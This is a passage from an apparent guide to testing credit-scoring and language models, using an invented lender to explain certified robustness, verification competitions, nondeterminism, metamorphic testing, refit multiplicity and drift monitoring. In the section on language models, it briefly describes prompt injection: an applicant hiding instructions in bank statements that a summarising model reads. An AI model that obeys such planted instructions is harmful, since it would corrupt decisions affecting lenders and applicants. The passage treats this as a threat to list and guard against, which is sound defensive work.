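A report on adversarial testing should give the threat model, the methods, the number of attempts per case, the time spent, the success rate and the typical size of the smallest successful change. It should also show that the attack works, for example by running it on a deliberately weakened copy of the model. If the attack also fails on that copy, its failure against the real model is not evidence of robustness. Accidental changes, such as typing errors, need a separate test because nobody chooses them to do damage.

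### Certified robustness

Certification is an attempt to replace the search with a proof that no permitted change can alter a decision. The proof is easy for the lender's logistic model. An applicant who scores 0.15 has a gap of 0.463, and the feasible changes in the threat model add up to 0.21, so no combination of them can lead to approval.

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee for more complicated models. The lender adds random noise to an applicant's inputs, scores many noisy copies and takes the majority decision. The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Suppose a share p of all possible noisy copies, more than half, would lead to the same decision. The majority can't change if the applicant alters the inputs by a total distance of less than

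R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations (0.84 becomes about 1). Distance here means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Altering the inputs moves the whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case is a straight boundary directly in the cloud's path, and even then the cloud must move by R before half of it has crossed.

For the applicant at 0.12, if the noise affects only utilisation and has a standard deviation of 10 points, the model declines about 84.7% of the copies. The formula then gives 10 × 1.024, or 10.2 points, the same distance as in the earlier table. In practice the lender has to estimate p. If it scores 1,000 copies and declines 847, the lower 95% confidence limit for p is about 82.7%, and the certified distance falls to 9.4 points. A lender that certified thousands of applicants would need a much stricter confidence level,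 since up to 5% of the certificates could otherwise be wrong.

The guarantee holds however the original model works, but it covers only the smoothed version. The lender must therefore use the majority vote for its real decisions, which takes 1,000 calculations per applicant instead of one. More noise extends the guarantee to larger changes but blurs real differences between applicants, so accuracy usually falls. Noise also makes little sense for inputs such as occupation, and before changes in income and utilisation can be added up, somebody must decide how many points of utilisation equal 1,000 of income.

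Formal verification uses mathematical methods to prove a property of the model itself. Ashmore and colleagues note that it typically produces a counterexample when the property is false. A common approach calculates limits on the score for a whole range of inputs at once. If the lower limit is above 0.10, this proves that the model's score leads to a decline for every application in the range. If the limits are too loose to tell, the software splits the range into smaller pieces and tries again, which can take a very long time.

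An annual competition tracks progress in neural network verification. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in the main track. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports 11 teams and 24 sets. The winning tool in 2026, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was written with Anthropic's Claude Code in two months and solved 3,108. Participants helped choose the problems, so these success rates may not hold for a bank's model.

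The competition also shows that an ordinary search can miss counterexamples. SuperSimple, an intentionally basic entry that searches by projected gradient descent, found 1,007 and missed at least 175 of those the winner found, although it took part in fewer sets of problems. In one set, the organisers use networks with hidden counterexamples designed to be hard for gradient search to find, so that they can catch tools that wrongly declare these networks safe.

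Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a required counterexample. The winner did so once, and the worst tool did so 955 times, partly because of a last-minute bug. A tester can check a counterexample by running it through the production model, but checking a claimed proof is much harder. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to produce proofs that others can check. Until then, a cautious tester would run two independent tools.

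Making a network robust also lowers its accuracy. One network in the competition, trained to be easy to certify, correctly labelled 83.5% of small photographs. The verifier could certify that the label would stay correct under any change of up to 2 steps on a 255-step colour scale for only 66.0% of them. For a similar network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%. Part of the first network's gap arose because the verifier ran out of time on 6.6% of the photographs.

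A proof covers only the specified property. A certificate for a 10-point change in utilisation does not cover applicants who can change it by 15 points, or a broker who submits forged payslips. The competition's new specification format can express properties that compare two runs of the same network. A lender could use this to try to prove that a higher income never raises the score, instead of checking small steps in income for a few applicants.

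### Language models

For a language model, the permitted set of changes is much harder to define. A limit on distance is of little use, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence and a completely rewritten request may mean the same thing. An attack can also arrive in material the system reads. If the lender used a language model to summarise bank statements, an applicant could hide instructions to the model in them. The threat model should therefore list every source of text an outsider can influence.

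An attack's success is also harder to judge. A loan is either approved or declined, but somebody has to decide whether a paragraph of advice is harmful, and two reviewers may disagree. Because outputs can vary, the tester should also report how many attempts the attacker gets. If an attack works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, the chance that it works at least once in 100 attempts is 63%.

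Vassilev and colleagues list public benchmarks and open-source tools for this kind of testing, but they also describe a theoretical limit, which is that if a model has any probability of producing an unwanted output, some prompt can trigger it. Testing can still remove the easy attacks and make the rest harder, but Vassilev and colleagues advise organisations to consider other protections as well, particularly where much depends on the model. The lender could let its language model extract figures from bank statements but give it no power to approve loans, and staff could compare a sample of the figures with the originals.

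## Testing stability across repeats, input changes, retraining and time

A model's answers can change unintentionally when a tester runs the same case twice, a clerk abbreviates an address, developers refit the model, or the economy changes. Stability is the degree to which outputs and error rates stay the same under these conditions. Each of the four needs its own test, because a model can pass one and fail another. The hypothetical lender's model, once frozen, gives an application the same score every time, but a recession can still make that score wrong.

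### Running the same input again

For the lender's model, a repeat test is conventional re-performance. The tester re-runs a few hundred stored applications and expects every score to match. A mismatch is a deviation with a traceable cause. For example, the software may fetch a fresh credit record on each run, or fill in a missing income with a random draw from similar applicants.

Language models are harder to test. They write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, by calculating a probability for each possible next token and drawing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same input should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often varies.

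A model can give different answers to the same input because computers round numbers, which means the order of addition can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gives an extreme example. If a computer adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, but if it does the subtraction first, it gets 0.1. A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and its software may add numbers in a different order depending on the batch's size, so a customer's answer can depend on how busy the server is.

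Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", both of which are correct. When the engineers rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten calculations are slower, and in a separate test on a smaller model, the same workload took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), such calculations have begun to appear in the software that runs language models, so a tester can ask a vendor whether they are available.

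Test results can also vary with the hardware. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four small models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one model's accuracy on 30 competition maths problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups. On a set of 500 problems, the figure was 1 point, and 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated the variation on both. Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation to the unpredictable timing of parallel calculations. Thinking Machines Lab and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) argue instead that changes in the batch are the main cause, since the calculations usually repeat exactly for a fixed batch. On either account, the tester should record the hardware and settings, because the result may not hold on other set-ups.

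Small numerical differences matter most when two continuations are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found negligible variation in token probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. Similarly, a tiny change in score affects the lender's decision only for applicants whose scores are close to 0.10.

In *LLM Output Drift* (2025), Khatchadourian and Franco ran five models on three financial tasks, 16 times under each set of conditions. At temperature zero, two small models gave identical outputs every time, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was only 12.5% consistent. Khatchadourian and Franco work for IBM, which makes one of the two small models, and they classify models of that size as suitable for all regulated tasks. The evidence is too thin to support that classification, because 16 identical runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true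 rate of differing outputs as high as 17%. The comparison also can't separate the effect of a model's size from the effects of other differences between the models and the software that runs them.

Their main measure treats two outputs as different if a single character differs. Their second measure, which is more useful for compliance work, compares the sources each output cites and the figures it contains, and allows figures to differ by up to 5%. A tester should likewise decide which differences count, because a changed loan decision matters more than a changed adjective.

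### Single-try and consistent accuracy

Suppose two models are each right on 97% of single tries. The first model's errors are independent, so its chance of being right five times in a row is 0.97⁵, or about 86%. The second always fails on the same 3% of cases and never on the rest, so it is right all five times on 97% of cases. A test with one try per case can't distinguish the two models. The difference affects the remedy, because a majority vote among five runs would cut the first model's error rate to about 0.03% but leave the second's at 3%.

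Real models fall between these extremes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, six times each. The questions came in families of four, an original and three close variants. From the six runs, the researchers estimated how often a model would answer correctly on all four tries at one question, and on all 16 tries at a family. They counted refusals as failures.

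| Model | Single try | All four tries | All four tries if errors were independent | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 83.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 60.9% | 31.3% | 25.6% |

The fourth column is calculated from the second and is not a result of the study. Each model did much better over four tries than it would have if its errors were independent, which means many of its errors, and nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's, were repeats of the same failure.

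The five best models got 96% to 98% of single tries right but averaged 85.8% on the family measure. The 85.8% is close to the 86% in the earlier calculation only by coincidence, because it comes from 16 tries at four different questions. Across all models, about half of the shortfall on the family measure came from questions a model got wrong on all six runs, and the rest came from questions it sometimes got right.

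Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development, and another language model graded the answers, so these percentages are not error rates for everyday use. The results still show that a repeat test can't replace an accuracy test, since a model that misreads one bank's statements the same way every time would pass the repeat test.

Because errors tend to recur, running old cases again adds much less information than testing new ones. If a tester runs each of n cases k times, the results are worth about

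n × k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

separate cases, where r is the correlation between errors on runs of the same case. With 200 cases, five runs each and a correlation of 0.8, that is 238 cases. A tester who entered 1,000 in the formula for the upper confidence limit would make the model look better than the evidence allows.

A more efficient plan is to run many cases twice, once when the server is busy and once when it is quiet, and to set a maximum share of cases on which the two runs may disagree. The sample-size formula for errors also works for disagreements.

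### Changing details that should not matter

Accuracy tests need the right answers, and the lender waits a year for them. Metamorphic testing doesn't need them, because it compares a model's outputs with each other. The tester states how the outputs should be related when an input is changed in a certain way, runs the model on both versions and records a violation if the relation doesn't hold. If adding a missed payment to an application lowers its estimated risk, something is probably wrong, whether or not the applicant would have repaid. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, traces the idea to a 1998 report by T.Y. Chen and two colleagues. As *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) points out, one relation can generate a huge number of tests without anyone checking the answers by hand.

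| Change to the invented application | Relation that should hold |
|---|---|
| List existing loans in a different order | The score stays the same |
| Write "12 High St" instead of "12 High Street" | The score stays the same |
| Add a missed payment | The score does not fall |
| Ask for a larger loan on the same income | The score does not fall |
| Supply a bank statement in another file format | The system extracts the same figures |

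*Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) applies a relation like the last one to systems that process documents with language models.

The other relations resemble those in NOMOS, a tool that Christakis, Eniser and colleagues present in *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022). The tester writes each relation in a short formal language, and NOMOS generates test cases and reports violations. The researchers trained a neural network and a decision tree on the German credit data that the scikit-learn tutorial also uses. They tested each model against ten relations, with 5,000 tests per relation. One relation was that a worse credit history should not make approval more likely.

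Both models violated six of the ten relations, although the neural network was more accurate, at 78% compared with 70%. The tool found nearly 300 distinct violations in each model. Across all the tasks, which also included images, speech and hotel reviews, the models violated 24 of 30 relations. These counts show that faults exist but not how often applicants would encounter them, because the tool alters inputs at random and discards duplicates.

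A model can also pass a test because the input being tested has little or no effect on its output. Six relations held for every credit or reoffending model that Christakis and colleagues tested, but for four of these relations the inputs involved almost never affected the outcome. A model that doesn't use employment history can't respond to it wrongly, and one that gives everybody a score of 0.50 satisfies every relation about scores in the lender's table. The tester should therefore also check that the inputs that ought to matter do change the score.

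Developers can use the violations to improve a model. Christakis and colleagues tried this with a system that lands a simulated spacecraft. In eight of ten attempts, the resulting system had fewer violations than one trained normally. As with attacks, the tester should withhold some relations from the developers.

Thousands of paired runs can be expensive if a vendor charges for each one. *Lazy Testing of Machine-Learning Models*, by Isychev, Wüstholz and Christakis, describes LAZ, an extension of NOMOS that skips runs that can't reveal a violation. For example, if the rule is that an approved applicant should stay approved after a pay rise, LAZ skips the second run when the model declines the applicant at the original salary. LAZ found as many violations as NOMOS and completed a median of 33% more tests per second.

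Metamorphic tests of language models produce more false alarms, because a small change in wording can alter the meaning. Terragni's group ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three older models, including GPT-4, and found an average failure rate of 18%. They examined 937 violations by hand and judged that about 62% were real. In others, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. If the 937 were typical, the true failure rate was about 11%.

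Ordinary variation between runs can also look like sensitivity to wording, so the tester needs to know how often the model's decision changes when an input is repeated exactly and how often it changes when the input is reworded. If those rates are 4% and 5%, the rewording probably has little effect.

The effect of a small shift in scores on the lender's decisions depends on how many applicants are near the threshold. In the invented test set, 120 people scored from 0.08 to just under 0.10. If their scores are evenly spread, a formatting change that raised every score by 0.002 would turn about 12 approvals into refusals. The average change in score could look trivial, so the tester should also report how many decisions change.

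### Refitting the model

A logistic regression refitted on the same loans gets essentially the same weights. Many other models start from random numbers and can come out differently each time, and any model may change when the lender uses a different sample of loans. Hardware and software can also affect training. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* cites experiments in which these effects varied the results about as much as a new random starting point did.

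Suppose the lender refits its model on a fresh sample of past loans. The new version approves 20 of the 100 applicants who scored between 0.10 and 0.12, and declines 20 of the 120 who scored just below 0.10. In each group of 20, two people would default and 18 would repay. The lender still approves 970 applicants, 53 of them still default, and the profit is still 176,000, so the two versions are equally good by every figure in the lender's written policy.

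Yet 40 applicants get a different decision, and 36 of them would have repaid. The 40 are 2.7% of all applicants but 18% of those within 0.02 of the threshold. This disagreement about individuals between equally accurate models is called predictive multiplicity. It is a form of underspecification, meaning that the data and the test give the developers no reason to prefer one of several acceptable models.

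To see who is affected, the tester can refit the model many times and record how much each applicant's score moves. Suppose each applicant's refitted scores are normally distributed around their current score, with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Invented applicant's current score | Chance that one refit approves | Chance that at least one of ten refits approves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.101 | 46% | 99.8% |
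| 0.105 | 31% | 98% |
| 0.11 | 16% | 82% |
| 0.12 | 2% | 21% |
| 0.13 | 0.1% | 1% |

If the scores of the 100 applicants are evenly spread and the refits are independent, one refit would approve about 20 of them, and at least one of ten refits would approve about 73. An applicant with a score of 0.13 would gain little from another refit, but for most of the 100, the refusal depends partly on which version the lender happened to put into production.

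The choice of version barely affects profit, since loans near 0.10 roughly break even, but it affects how the lender can explain a refusal. Telling an applicant scored at 0.105 that they were declined because of their card balance is misleading if nearly a third of equally good models would have approved them with the same balance. The harm also grows if several lenders buy the same model, because one quirk could lead all of them to refuse the same person.

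Changes that cancel out overall may not cancel out within each group. If all 20 newly approved applicants were in group A and all 20 newly declined ones were in group B, the approval rates would become 72% and 50%. The impact ratio would fall from 0.77 to 0.69 with no change in profit.

The lender could set a limit on changed decisions, such as 3% of applicants, above which somebody must explain the changes before release. The limit should be above zero, because a refit that changes no decisions has little use. The lender should also report how many of the changed decisions were within 0.02 of the threshold. If the threshold is 0.10, a refit that reverses decisions for people who scored 0.02 or 0.40 is more likely to contain a data error than one that reorders people close to 0.10.

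Averaging the scores of several refits can reduce the problem. With ten independent refits, the standard deviation would fall from 0.01 to about 0.003. The averaged model would need its own tests, though, and averaging can't remove an error that all ten refits share, such as one caused by a mislabelled year of loans. An underwriter could also review applicants whose decision varies between refits.

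### Measuring drift

A frozen model still faces new applicants. Drift is a change over time in the cases a model sees, or in how those cases relate to outcomes. Lenders commonly check for the first kind with the population stability index (PSI). They divide the scores into bins, then compare the share of applicants in each bin at a baseline date (e) with the current share (a):

PSI = Σ (a − e) × ln(a / e)

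Both factors are positive when a share rises and negative when it falls, so each term is zero or more, and changes in different bins can't cancel out.

| Invented bin | Baseline share (e) | Current share (a) | (a − e) × ln(a / e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 25% | 20% | 0.011 |
| Second | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Third | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Highest scores | 25% | 30% | 0.009 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.020 |

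By convention, a value below 0.10 needs no action, a value from 0.10 to 0.25 needs a closer look, and a value above 0.25 suggests a major change. The logarithm can't be calculated for an empty bin, so analysts usually merge that bin with a neighbouring one.

The customary limits ignore sample size. If nothing has really changed, chance alone produces an average index of roughly

(number of bins − 1) × (1 / baseline cases + 1 / current cases)

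With ten bins and 200 cases in each sample, this is 9 × (1/200 + 1/200), or 0.09, just below the alarm level of 0.10. About a third of such comparisons would exceed that level even if both samples came from the same population.

| Baseline cases | Current cases | Average PSI from chance | Level that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 1,500 | 200 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
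| 1,500 | 1,500 | 0.012 | 0.02 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

The table uses ten bins throughout. A limit of 0.10 suits a lender that compares 200 new applicants with a baseline of 1,500. With 10,000 cases in each sample, an index of 0.02 would be far too large to be due to chance, though the change might still be too small to matter. The tester should first work out how large an index chance alone would produce, then judge whether any change beyond that affects decisions.

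A more serious weakness is that the formula does not include outcomes. If the same mix of people applied but a recession doubled the default rate in each bin, the share of applicants in every bin would stay the same and the index would be exactly zero. On the invented test set, defaults among approved applicants would rise from 53 to 106, and the lender's profit of 176,000 would become a loss of 36,000.

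The index can also give false alarms. If an advertising campaign attracts more people with secure jobs, the scores will shift towards the low end, but the model may be just as accurate as before. Calculating the index separately for each input helps to find the source of a shift, but it also increases the chance of a false alarm, as testing many groups does in a fairness audit.

### Waiting for outcomes

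To find out whether the scores still mean the same thing, the lender must compare predicted and actual defaults. Suppose it approves 100 loans a month and expects 5.5% to default within 12 months. It could raise an alarm when a month's loans produce ten or more defaults. This would happen for about 5% of months if nothing had changed, and for about two-thirds of months if the default rate had doubled.

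That is reasonable power for so few loans, but the full result arrives a year late. While waiting, the lender makes another 1,200 loans. At the doubled rate, those loans would lose about 45,000, whereas the lender expected them to earn about 218,000.

| What the lender monitors | Delay | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| PSI of new applicants' scores | Days | A change in risk among people with the same scores |
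| Two missed payments in the first three months | 3 months | Defaults that come later without early warning |
| Defaults within 12 months | 12 months | Good applicants the lender declined |
| Defaults in a random sample of applicants the model would decline | 12 months | Small changes, because the sample is small |

The lender needs both fast and slow measures. An early rise in missed payments is a good reason to look for a cause or lend more cautiously, and the 12-month figures later show whether the warning was right. Over several years, the lender can learn how well the early measure predicts the later one.

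Suspending the model after every monthly alarm would also be disruptive, because chance alone would trigger a suspension about once every 20 months. A less disruptive first response is to send applicants who score between 0.07 and 0.10 to an underwriter while the analysts investigate.

Some systems can be checked without this delay. If a language model extracts incomes from payslips, staff can compare a random sample with the originals on the same day, so the organisation doesn't need to wait for customers to complain.

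### When to test again

If a rule has not changed, auditors can rely partly on an earlier baseline and a log of program changes. A model needs retesting for more reasons, and the lender should list them before the model goes live. Each reason requires repeating only some of the earlier tests.

| Event at the invented lender | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| A new kind of applicant, such as those who come through brokers | Default rate, calibration near 0.10 and group comparisons for the new applicants, plus a new threat model |
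| A new input or data supplier | Source checks, proxy checks, metamorphic relations, adversarial tests and everything listed for a refit |
| A refit on newer loans | Default rate, calibration, group comparisons, adversarial tests and the share of decisions that change |
| A threshold change from 0.10 to 0.12 | Boundary values in the code, default rate among approved applicants, approval and refusal rates by group, and attacks on applicants near 0.12 |
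| A change in the cost of a default | The threshold calculation and, if the threshold moves, the tests in the row above |
| A vendor update | Repeats and metamorphic relations first, then everything listed for a refit if outputs have changed |
| A drift or outcome alarm | Calibration and group comparisons on recent cases |
| No event for a year | Default rate, group comparisons and an updated set of attacks |

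Changing the threshold does not change the scores, so the tester need not repeat the tests of the scores. Retraining the model can change everything that depends on the scores, but the boundary tests of the decision software remain valid if that software has not changed.

Vendor updates are the easiest event to miss. While Kelly and colleagues were preparing their study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash, so customers who hadn't updated their software would have received answers from a different model. The software around a model can also change its output. Khatchadourian and Franco mention that Anthropic reported such a case in September 2025, when an error in compiling the software that selects tokens caused random anomalies in Claude's output at certain batch sizes.

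Contracts can require a vendor to give notice of updates, but the customer should also check independently. One method is to run the same 200 inputs every day and compare the answers with stored ones. If the model normally gives a different answer on 4% of them, chance alone would produce 14 or more differences on about 3% of days, or roughly one day a month. After a single day with that many differences, the customer should run the inputs again. Several such days in a row suggest that something has changed. Terragni similarly recommends rerunning metamorphic tests whenever the model, the prompt or the setting changes, and watching for a shift in the failure rate.

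The list can only include events somebody thought of. Suppose after a flood the government lets borrowers skip payments for six months. Recorded defaults fall, while the mix of applicants and the model's scores stay the same, so every monitor shows no change or an improvement. The losses appear only when payments resume. Staff who speak to borrowers would probably hear about their difficulties long before then, so the lender should let staff request a retest without waiting for an alarm.
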